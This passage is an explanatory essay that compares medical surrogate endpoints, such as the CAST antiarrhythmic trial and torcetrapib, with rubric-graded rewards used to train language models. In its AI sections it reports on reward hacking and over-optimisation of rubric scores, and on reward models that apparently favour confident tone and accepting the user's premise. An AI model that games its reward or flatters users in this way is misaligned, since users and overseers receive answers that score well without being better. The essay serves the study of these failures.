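# Surrogate endpoints in medicine as a precedent for rubric-graded AI rewards

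## Surrogate endpoints and rubric rewards: what they are and why they are used

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the result patients care about. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes, because a drug's effect on blood pressure shows up early, while counting strokes requires following many people for a long time. Developers of large language models now make a similar substitution. The results of medical advice, a legal memo or a research plan arrive late or go unrecorded, so a second model grades each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and the developers train the first model on the grade.

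Medicine has used surrogate endpoints under regulation for decades. Some of these measures have proved reliable, but others improved while patients died. Whether this experience applies to graded AI answers depends on how similar the two practices are.

### Markers, patient outcomes and two legal grades

A patient outcome is the result a treatment is meant to improve. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, describe it as how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". A marker is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that a doctor can take before anyone knows the patient outcome. It becomes a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it in place of that outcome. For example, a scan is a marker when it helps a doctor choose one patient's next dose, but the same scan is a surrogate endpoint when a trial relies on it to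 judge a new drug.

US law recognises two grades of surrogate, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, reprints the definition in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. Surrogates of the higher grade, which people in the field call validated, are "known to predict clinical benefit" and can support ordinary approval. Examples are blood pressure for hypertension and undetectable virus in the blood for HIV. Surrogates of the lower grade are only "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". They can support accelerated approval, which is provisional and calls for a later confirmatory trial of the patient outcome. The table lists the clearing of amyloid plaques from the brain in Alzheimer's disease as a surrogate of this grade. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), a series of essays from a US think tank, traces the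 distinction to Robert Temple, who worked at the FDA in the 1980s.

The FDA accepts surrogates case by case, considering the disease, the patients, how the drug works and what other treatments exist. It warns developers not to assume that a surrogate accepted in one programme will be accepted in another. Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested statistically whether treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on patients, and some surrogates seem to remain accepted mainly because of precedent. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers in chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) that linked treatment effects on the marker to effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong links.

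### What a surrogate saves

Osteoporosis weakens bones, and the outcome that matters to patients is fractures. According to the second essay in the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* series, a late-stage trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, runs for three to five years or longer, and costs more than $500 million. A trial that measures bone density instead might need 500 to 1,000 people and cost less than $100 million.

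The essay also puts the length of a bone-density trial at under 18 months, which is too short for the measure that regulators accepted. After researchers pooled data from 50 trials, the FDA (2025) qualified the change in hip bone density at 24 months as a validated surrogate in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis. The agency says fracture trials take two to five years, so using bone density shortens a trial by roughly zero to three years. The larger benefit is the reduction in the number of participants, which is at least tenfold on these estimates.

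Fracture trials need more participants than bone density trials because fractures are infrequent. Most participants never have one, so the comparison between drug and placebo depends on the few who do, whereas everyone's bone density measurements contribute to the comparison. DeMets and colleagues add that patient outcomes usually have several causes, which reduces the effect a trial can expect from any one treatment and requires still more participants.

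Cheaper trials also change which drugs companies try to develop. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours. Short-term surrogates are the basis for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours. The two groups differ in other ways, so the gap in spending proves little by itself, but the study also estimated that each year cut from the time to market raises research spending by 7 to 23%. For some treatments, the realistic alternative to a surrogate is no trial. The head of a small company with an osteoporosis drug in development told the Institute that a fracture trial would be prohibitively expensive for a firm of its size.

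### From a rubric to a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often supply the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests, but it cannot score advice to a patient in these ways.

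Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, fill the gap with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria for one prompt, the prompt being the question or instruction the model receives. The model writes an answer. A judge, which is another model (many papers call it a verifier), decides yes or no on each criterion. The weights of the criteria met add up to a score, and reinforcement learning runs on that score, the rubric reward:

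$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *ŷ* is the answer, and *k* is the number of criteria in the rubric. Criterion *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds that criterion met and 0 otherwise.

One of the paper's medical prompts concerns a man of 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 to begin with, because correcting the imbalance too fast carries its own risks. The full rubric has seven criteria. Take four of them, and an answer that gets the calculation and the dose right but leaves out the reasons for caution:

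| Criterion | Weight | Judge's decision | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | no | 0 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | yes | −1 |
| Total | 13 | | 9 |

The score is 9/13, or about 0.69. The negative weight also reduces the denominator, so an answer that met the first three criteria and avoided the fourth would get 14/13, more than full marks. Dividing by the positive weights alone would fix this and give 9/14, or 0.64. Gunjal and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by wording such pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving them a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.7 for important ones. With those weights,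 the same answer earns 2.0 out of 3.6, or 0.56.

The spread from 0.56 to 0.69 matters less than it may seem, because training compares answers with one another. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes 16 answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose another of the 16 recommends the same dose and adds two sentences on why to go slowly. It scores 14/13, and training moves the model towards answers like it, even though a doctor who followed either answer would give the patient the same 150 mEq.

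### What the method achieved, and how far it has spread

Gunjal and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one on about 20,000 medical prompts and the other on about 20,000 scientific ones. Larger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The main baseline was a judge that marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with this baseline, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark from 1 to 10, rather than using the weighted sum.

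Part of the gain came from better information. In a further experiment with HealthBench prompts, a model trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9% on 1,000 held-out prompts. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it used rubrics written from reference answers. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer gave 32.0%, barely better than the reference answer alone. The weights and the pitfall criteria made little difference. Training without the pitfall criteria gave the same score as training with them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this may be because a model asked to invent pitfalls has trouble anticipating the errors that matter.

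HealthBench is also scored by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the test answers and the training answers, so some of the 31% gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because the questions have known answers, but it is much smaller. Neither test involves a patient, so in medical terms the paper shows that training on one marker improves two others.

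The method still spread quickly. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined the weaknesses of rubric training later that year. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes rubrics used in evaluation, in training, and in AI agents that write and revise their own criteria. Some of these rubrics draw on legal statutes or financial guidelines. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on rubric training for AI "co-scientists", creative writing and long research reports, as well as a training environment for emergency medicine. (Reward hacking means earning the score without the quality the score is meant to measure.) Research papers are an imperfect guide to what companies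 do with their commercial models, but these leave little doubt that rubrics are used well beyond one laboratory.

### How the two fields line up

The comparison with medicine needs a consistent mapping between the two fields, because it is easy to confuse an answer, a model and a change to a model. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), from the music-streaming company Spotify, provides most of that mapping by treating each change to an AI product as the equivalent of a medical trial.

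| Medicine | AI |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Model change, such as a training run or a new prompt |
| Patient | A single answer, or the user who receives it |
| Marker | Rubric score |
| Patient outcome | Real-world outcome |
| Randomised trial | A/B test, in which some users get the old version and some the new |

A real-world outcome is what an AI output leads to for the person or organisation that uses it. Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. A judge scores whether the agent's reply resolves the customer's ticket correctly. The outcome is whether the problem is really solved, with no transfer to a human and no second complaint within seven days. This outcome is unusually easy to measure because it is known within a week and the company records it. A contract failing in court six years later is an outcome with neither advantage. A general-purpose model also has many outcomes,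 whereas a drug trial usually has one or two.

A marker can be associated with an outcome in two distinct ways. An individual-level association means that patients with better markers also have better outcomes, or that answers with higher scores also help people more. A trial-level association means that treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more, or, for AI, that model changes that raise the score more also do more good. Statisticians often summarise the trial-level association with R², the share (from 0 to 1) of the variation in effects on the outcome that can be predicted from effects on the marker. The trial-level association applies to a treatment class, a set of treatments or model changes similar enough to share one relation between marker and outcome.

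A developer can learn whether a change that raised the score was worth making only from the trial-level association. Schultzberg proves that a score can meet a strict statistical condition inside every experiment and still carry no information about which changes will help. For drugs, DeMets and colleagues similarly require that a valid surrogate marker correlate strongly with the outcome and that the treatment's effect on the marker capture its whole net effect on the patient. If the treatment also affects the outcome without going through the marker, the second requirement fails, even though the marker and outcome may still be strongly correlated. Most checks on AI judges measure only agreement with human graders, which is closer to checking that a blood-pressure cuff reads correctly than to testing either requirement.

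### Choosing by a score and training on it

A developer can use a rubric score to choose which finished version of a system to release, or as a reward that changes the system during training. Drug trials resemble the first use. A company picks its compound partly for its effect on a marker, but the molecule does not change during the trial.

The papers that borrow surrogate theory for AI are mostly about the first use. Schultzberg asks when a team may release a change on its score alone. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat a judge's scores as a surrogate for costlier labels. They fit the scores to a small sample of those labels, then use another small sample to check whether the fit still holds for each new system. Their costly labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap grader can stand in for an expensive one. It doesn't show that either can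 stand in for what happens to users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) applies the theory to language models that replace human participants in an experiment, and warns that nobody can verify that the replacement is valid when the treatment is truly novel.

A rubric score that is good enough for choosing between two finished systems may become unreliable when it is the target of training. Each round of training rewards whatever raised the score in the round before, including tricks that the rubric's writers never imagined. Over-optimisation is training past the point where real quality stops rising or begins to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has an example in which the training score kept climbing after a separate reference score had peaked and begun to fall. To detect this, researchers need a second measure that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based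 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unanimous verdict of three stronger models, which it treats as a better reference but not as ground truth, so the second measure is also a surrogate. The medical literature has less to offer on using a surrogate as a training target than on any other point.

### The dispute about slow feedback

Training models directly on real-world outcomes is not feasible for most professional work. One pass through the medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards*, at 16 answers each, requires about 320,000 graded answers, while a fracture trial with 16,000 people takes years and mainly yields one comparison between a drug and its alternative. If graded scores can stand in for slow outcomes, models can improve at medicine, law or research as fast as judges can grade their answers. Otherwise, progress in these fields has to wait to see whether patients recover and for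 experiments to be repeated, even if models improve quickly at tasks a computer can check.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see signs of the second pattern. They expect AI capabilities overall to keep improving quickly, but describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. The essay continues an argument from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

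The chasm fits the idea that slow feedback holds models back, but developers may instead have spent less effort on open-ended tasks so far, or written poor rubrics for them. Kapoor and colleagues call these their first results and plan to repeat the tests with newer models. A reviewer's verdict on a paper is itself an early measure, since the value of research may take years to show. A rubric-trained model would count against their view if its higher scores went with better results for its users over several successive model changes, in a field where those results are slow to arrive.

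Kapoor and colleagues use the clinical trial as their example of a bottleneck. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that trials take years whatever the AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but think the analysis should begin there, by asking whether testing can go faster. Medicine already uses surrogate endpoints to speed up testing, but getting one officially qualified for osteoporosis took twelve years of work, even though doctors had been measuring the marker since the 1980s.

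## How a treatment can improve the marker and harm the patient

In the 1980s, cardiologists had an easily measured marker that no large trial had checked against deaths. Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats often cause no symptoms, but survivors who have them are more likely to die suddenly, typically when the ventricles fall into a rhythm too fast or chaotic to pump blood. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* cites data linking short runs of these beats, more than a week after the attack, to double the risk of sudden death. Several drugs could suppress the beats, and a portable heart monitor showed whether they had. Doctors reasoned that stopping the beats would prevent the deaths.

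### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After an encouraging pilot study, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this reasoning. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's public registration, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 centres began the trial in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400 patients. The trial used encainide, flecainide and moricizine, which all block sodium channels, the pores through which charge enters heart muscle cells at the start of a beat.

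Patients qualified if they had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each then took one or more of the drugs, unblinded, while doctors looked for one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this first phase, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 were randomly assigned to receive either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. The design favoured the theory, because everyone in the comparison had a marker that responded to treatment. It also excluded from the comparison anyone who died on a drug during the first phase.

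When the trial's safety board looked at the interim data in April 1989, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. An editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes the board as surprised by this. The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

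| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Deaths from other heart causes also rose, mainly because patients on the drugs were more likely to die of shock after another heart attack. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups. A trial that tracked all of these but not deaths would have shown fewer extra heartbeats in the treated group and little other difference between the groups.

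Moricizine had not contributed to the excess deaths, so the trial continued with that drug alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators changed the design to give the drug a better chance of showing a benefit. They allowed a higher dose and enrolled patients sooner after the heart attack and with weaker hearts, who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They also added a placebo group to the early dose-adjustment phase. This revealed that patients on moricizine died at an excessive rate during their first two weeks on the drug, a danger the first design would have hidden.

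CAST-II also stopped early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that in the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia, against 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The harm from moricizine therefore came mostly at the start, whereas encainide and flecainide kept killing patients who had already tolerated them.

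### Separating the marker from the drug

A simple causal model divides what a treatment does into a part that passes through the marker and a direct effect that doesn't:

$$\text{effect on outcome} = (\text{effect on marker} \times \text{marker's own effect on outcome}) + \text{direct effect}$$

In an invented example, 4 of every 100 patients with extra heartbeats die each year, and the extra beats cause 2 of those deaths. A drug stops the extra beats in 80 of every 100 patients, which should prevent 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 deaths per 100 patients a year. But the drug also directly causes 4 more deaths per 100, whether or not the extra beats stop. The net effect is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 more deaths per 100 patients a year.

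| Invented example | Patients | Deaths per 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo, beats continue | 100 | 4 |
| Drug, beats stop | 80 | 6 |
| Drug, beats continue | 20 | 8 |
| Drug, everyone | 100 | 6.4 |

A doctor who saw only the treated patients would notice that 6 per 100 died among those whose abnormal beats had stopped, compared with 8 per 100 among the rest. The doctor would conclude, correctly in this example, that suppressing the beats saves lives, and would keep prescribing the drug even though it increases deaths.

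With real patients, even the conclusion about suppression would be shaky, since people whose extra beats respond to a drug may be healthier to begin with. Among CAST patients with very weak hearts, those whose extra beats were suppressed by the lowest dose of the first drug had roughly a third less risk of death or cardiac arrest. A later analysis of the placebo patients found no relation between the number of extra beats and death. The group had only 26 deaths, so the analysis could have missed a weak relation, but the marker's own effect may have been close to zero.

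CAST measured only the sum of the two parts, which was 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months. If the extra beats were harmless, the direct effect was also 4.8. If suppressing them instead prevented every death from arrhythmia that the placebo group suffered, about 2.2 per 100, the direct effect was about 7.0. These patients were at fairly low risk, which limited how many deaths the drugs could prevent through the marker, but nothing similarly limited how many they could cause. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports one-year mortality on placebo of 3.9%, lower than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors.

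The investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanism behind the deaths was unknown, and it is still partly a guess. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) describes one explanation, in which blocking sodium channels slows the electrical wave that travels through the heart. A wave can circle a patch of scar indefinitely if the tissue ahead has recovered by the time the wave returns. This requires the wavelength (the wave's speed multiplied by the tissue's recovery time) to be shorter than the path around the scar. As an illustration, a wave moving at 0.5 metres a second through tissue that recovers in a quarter of a second has a wavelength of 12.5 cm, so it dies out on a 10 cm path. At 0.3 metres a second, the wavelength falls to 7.5 cm and the wave can keep circling. If this explanation is right, the drugs' basic action also causes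 the harm, so a chemist could not simply remove the harmful effect.

Lengthening the recovery time should in theory have the opposite effect. A later trial tested this in similar patients with another drug, d-sotalol, and Lane and Tinker report that 5.0% died on the drug, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

### Routes to failure

In 1996, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed the ways a surrogate can fail. Each diagram shows arrows running from a disease to the patient outcome, but the positions of the marker and the treatment vary from one to the next.

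In one diagram, the marker is not on the path from disease to outcome. For example, a scarred heart may cause both extra beats and fatal rhythms. If so, the extra beats can help predict who will die, but removing them doesn't prevent deaths because the scar remains.

In another diagram, the disease leads to the outcome by several paths, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the marker. In CAST, 10 of the 26 deaths on placebo had causes other than arrhythmia, so even perfect suppression of arrhythmias would not have prevented them. A treatment like this may help, but less than its effect on the marker would suggest.

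A treatment can also help the patient without improving the marker. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) writes that blood pressure might be a useful surrogate for coronary heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. A company that judged a cholesterol drug by its effect on blood pressure could discard an effective drug.

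The remaining diagram shows a treatment that acts on the outcome by a mechanism outside the disease process. This is the direct effect in the equation, and many drugs that failed because of side effects are examples. In the other three diagrams, the marker is useless or it overstates or understates the treatment's benefit, but here a treatment can produce a real improvement in the marker and still do net harm.

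Fleming, Garnett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* that even when a marker lies on the causal path to the outcome, researchers often don't know how much it must change, or for how long, to benefit patients. The paper ranks markers by how doctors can use them. A marker that only correlates with the outcome across patients is at the lowest level, where it helps with prognosis. The evidence on extra heartbeats never supported a higher level.

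### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice published the best-known condition for a valid surrogate in April 1989, the month in which CAST's safety board met. Prentice wanted the word "surrogate" to carry a guarantee: a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the marker should also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. To make this checkable, Prentice turned it into a condition on death rates:

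$$\lambda_T(t;\, S(t),\, x) = \lambda_T(t;\, S(t))$$

Here *λ<sub>T</sub>* is the death rate at time *t* among patients still alive, *S(t)* is the history of the marker up to then, and *x* is the treatment. The condition requires that, once a patient's marker history is known, the treatment gives no further information about the risk of death. The marker must also predict the outcome, or the condition would be trivial. The invented drug fails the condition because, among patients whose beats continue, 8 per 100 die on the drug and 4 per 100 die on placebo.

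Prentice uses breast cancer screening to show how hard it is to find a marker that passes. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by how many women were diagnosed with advanced cancer, without waiting to count deaths. For this to work, cancers that fall outside the definition of "advanced" must carry almost no risk of death, and women whose cancers meet the definition must die at the same rate whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement tends to violate the second, because it adds milder cancers that screening may have caught at a more treatable stage.

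Checking the condition also requires outcome data from a trial of the treatment in question. Once researchers have those data, they have little need for the surrogate with that treatment, so it is mainly useful for extending the result to similar treatments. In a small trial, researchers who adjust for the marker may find no significant remaining treatment effect either because the condition holds or because there were too few deaths to show that it doesn't. Molenberghs (2002) points out that the condition matches Prentice's original definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary, such as dead or alive.

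Another problem is that treatment affects the marker. In the invented example, the beats continue in every patient on placebo, but only in the stubborn cases on the drug. If stubborn cases have sicker hearts, comparing patients whose beats continue in the two arms of the trial exaggerates the drug's direct effect. With a different pattern of illness, the same comparison could conceal it. Randomisation makes the two arms alike at the start, but it doesn't ensure that patients who later share a marker value are alike.

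Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. By then, a large American trial of heart disease prevention had changed blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, three of the best-established risk factors in medicine, without producing the expected difference in coronary deaths.

### When every link looks favourable

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the marker and a better marker improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with markers that satisfy several published criteria for a surrogate.

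The obvious cause of this paradox is a direct effect of the drug that bypasses the marker, but differences between patients can produce it without one. Suppose a drug lowers a harmful marker by one unit in 80 of 100 patients and raises it by one unit in the other 20. Each unit changes the risk of death by 1 percentage point in the 80 and by 10 points in the 20. Lowering the marker would help every patient, and the drug lowers it by an average of 0.6 units. Multiplying that by the average effect of a unit, 2.8 points, would give a prediction of 1.7 fewer deaths. In fact, the drug prevents 0.8 deaths among the 80 and causes 2 among the 20, a net increase of 1.2 deaths.

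The same arithmetic applies to a model change that slightly improves the answers to many routine questions and spoils the answers to a few urgent ones. The average score rises, but more people may come to harm. Statisticians are still working on how to tell when a trial's conclusion is vulnerable to the surrogate paradox. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) is one recent attempt.

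Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification to address the problem of comparing unlike patients. As Wolfson and Henn (2014) explain in *Hard, harder, hardest*, the method groups patients by what their marker would be on the treatment and what it would be on the control. This pair of values is a fixed trait of the patient, like age, so the patients on treatment and on control remain comparable within each group. With a good surrogate, treatment doesn't affect the outcome in patients whose marker would be the same either way (causal necessity), but it does in patients whose marker would change enough (causal sufficiency).

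Each patient receives either the treatment or the placebo, so nobody can observe the patient's marker value under both. Wolfson and Henn describe assumptions that can supply the missing value. For instance, if the marker is a breakdown product of the drug, every patient would have a value of zero on placebo. Many of these assumptions cannot be confirmed with data.

CAST came unusually close to observing the pair, because its first phase showed how every patient's beats responded to a drug, including patients who later received placebo. If the patients' beats would have continued without treatment, everyone in the randomised comparison belonged to the group whose marker the drug changes. The drugs made a large difference to that group's risk, so a result like this satisfies Wolfson and Henn's definition of causal sufficiency, which requires a difference in risk but doesn't specify the direction.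 Patients whose beats the drugs could not suppress did not enter the randomised comparison, but they would have been more informative. The drugs had little effect on them through the marker, so a randomised comparison of these patients would have come close to measuring the direct effect by itself.

### Signs of a good answer and parts of one

Whether anyone benefits from a rise in a model's rubric score during training depends on which criteria produced it. Length, clear structure and careful hedging may accompany good answers because people who know a subject tend to write that way. But training can add these traits to a model's answers without adding the knowledge.

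Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for listing other possible causes and 1 for organising the answer under headings. Before training, 70% of answers tell the user to call an ambulance and 40% meet each of the other criteria. Training raises the other two figures to 90% but leaves the first at 70%. The average score rises from 0.59 to 0.78, yet no more users are told to call for help. If the longer answers lead a few users to overlook that advice, training also has a harmful direct effect.

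A similar problem arose in language models before rubrics. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers once trained translation and summarisation systems by rewarding output that shared more words with a human reference text. Good translations share many words with the reference, but the trained systems produced the right words in clumsy, unnatural sentences. The problem shrank considerably when researchers moved to measures that compared meaning.

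It is harder to see which qualities today's reward models score highly. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers without giving reasons. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) looks for the written rubrics that best describe what such models have learned. One language model proposes rubrics, a judge uses each rubric to choose between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning rewards rubrics that make the judge's choices match the reward model's. The paper applies this method to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies.

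A top-scoring rubric for the general users put relevance and concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The reward model also seemed to score answers higher for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise, and lower for excessive caution. The experts' rubric put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions, and it penalised invented details. So hedging may lose points with one group of graders and earn them with another. Length did not reliably raise scores, since both rubrics marked down some kinds of wordiness.

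In the clearest example, a reward model trained on people's judgements of appearance scored web pages with the same content and different designs. It gave a higher score to the page with the better layout, although that page's buttons were broken.

The rubrics are approximate: for the general users, they agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so not every difference between the rubrics reflects a difference in taste. Sodhi and colleagues did not test whether training a model on the rubrics made its answers worse, though they name that experiment as a next step. Their warning that training on the general users' preferences could amplify confident falsehoods is a plausible prediction from the causal model. The web page is firmer evidence because anyone can test it by clicking the buttons.

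A defender of rubrics can reply that many criteria, unlike extra heartbeats, are part of the outcome itself. Naming the right diagnosis is part of a good answer to a diagnostic question, so a model that learns to do it more often gives better answers in that respect. Medicine has markers like this too. Prentice considers using deaths in the first two years of a trial as a surrogate for deaths over the whole trial. Early deaths are part of the total, and the only further condition is that treatment doesn't affect the death rate after those two years.

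The reply is right about an important class of criteria, and it is a good reason to write rubrics around what the user has to know or do. It addresses the worry that the marker lies off the causal path, but not direct effects, for the same reason that Prentice still needs a condition on the later deaths. An answer can name the right diagnosis and also recommend a dangerous dose, or bury the diagnosis in a list of ten. A rubric can include criteria against such errors, but someone has to foresee them, and the pitfall criteria that a model wrote for Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics made no difference to the results. Even the right diagnosis contributes to the patient's recovery only if the user believes it and acts on it.

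AI developers have one advantage over doctors in finding direct effects. A patient cannot take both the drug and the placebo, but a developer can send the same question to the old and new models and have the judge score both answers. This gives the pair of marker values that principal stratification needs. The developer then shows the user one of the answers at random and records what happens. In the customer-support case, suppose the two versions score the same on a set of tickets, but 12% of the customers shown the new version's reply complain again, compared with 9% of those shown the old one's. If there are enough tickets to rule out chance, the new version is doing harm that the rubric doesn't measure. The method works best for single replies, because in a longer conversation the user's next message depends on which answer they saw first. The company must also record what happened to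 the user, which it can seldom do for medical or legal advice.

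## Harms and benefits that the measure does not count

The drugs in CAST improved a marker that may never have affected patients' health. A drug can also improve a marker that does affect health and still harm patients through an effect that the marker does not measure. Doctors have seen this with drugs for cholesterol, diabetes and cancer, and they have also seen drugs help patients without changing the marker.

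### Torcetrapib

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle. People with more cholesterol in low-density particles (LDL) tend to have more heart attacks, while people with more in high-density particles (HDL) tend to have fewer. A protein called CETP transfers cholesterol from HDL to LDL, and Pfizer developed the drug torcetrapib to block it. If both associations were causal, the drug would protect the heart by raising HDL cholesterol and by lowering LDL cholesterol.

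*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, which tested this idea. The investigators randomised 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease to take either atorvastatin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, or atorvastatin plus torcetrapib.

| Measurement | Result with torcetrapib |
|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol after 12 months | up 72.1% |
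| LDL cholesterol after 12 months | down 24.9% |
| Systolic blood pressure after 12 months | up 5.4 mmHg |
| Risk of a major cardiovascular event | 25% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%) |
| Risk of death | 58% higher (14% to 119%) |

Torcetrapib raised HDL from 49 to 83 mg/dL, according to the review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, which was a very large increase for the field. Pfizer had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years but stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. The medical news service MDedge reported 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 on atorvastatin alone at the analysis that prompted the decision.

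*Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* notes that the drug added only 0.4 deaths and 1.2 cardiovascular events per 100 patients. A trial with 500 people in each group would have measured the change in cholesterol very precisely, but it would have had only about two extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

Part of the harm probably came from something other than blocking CETP. Torcetrapib raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt, and it raised blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP. Blood pressure doesn't simply explain the deaths, though. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, and that deaths increased from causes outside the heart and blood vessels too. (Patients whose pressure rises a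 lot may differ from the others in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.)

Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, looked for the mechanism in stored blood samples. Earlier researchers had found 200 proteins whose levels changed within three months on torcetrapib. Brody and colleagues set aside those that cholesterol affects. For 95 of the rest, they used people's inherited differences in protein levels to estimate how each change affects health. Seventeen appeared to affect at least one of 19 outcomes, and the estimates for four of those were consistent with the rise in blood pressure. The result is provisional, because sildenafil lowers blood pressure by blocking one of the four proteins, while the genetic estimate suggests the opposite effect.

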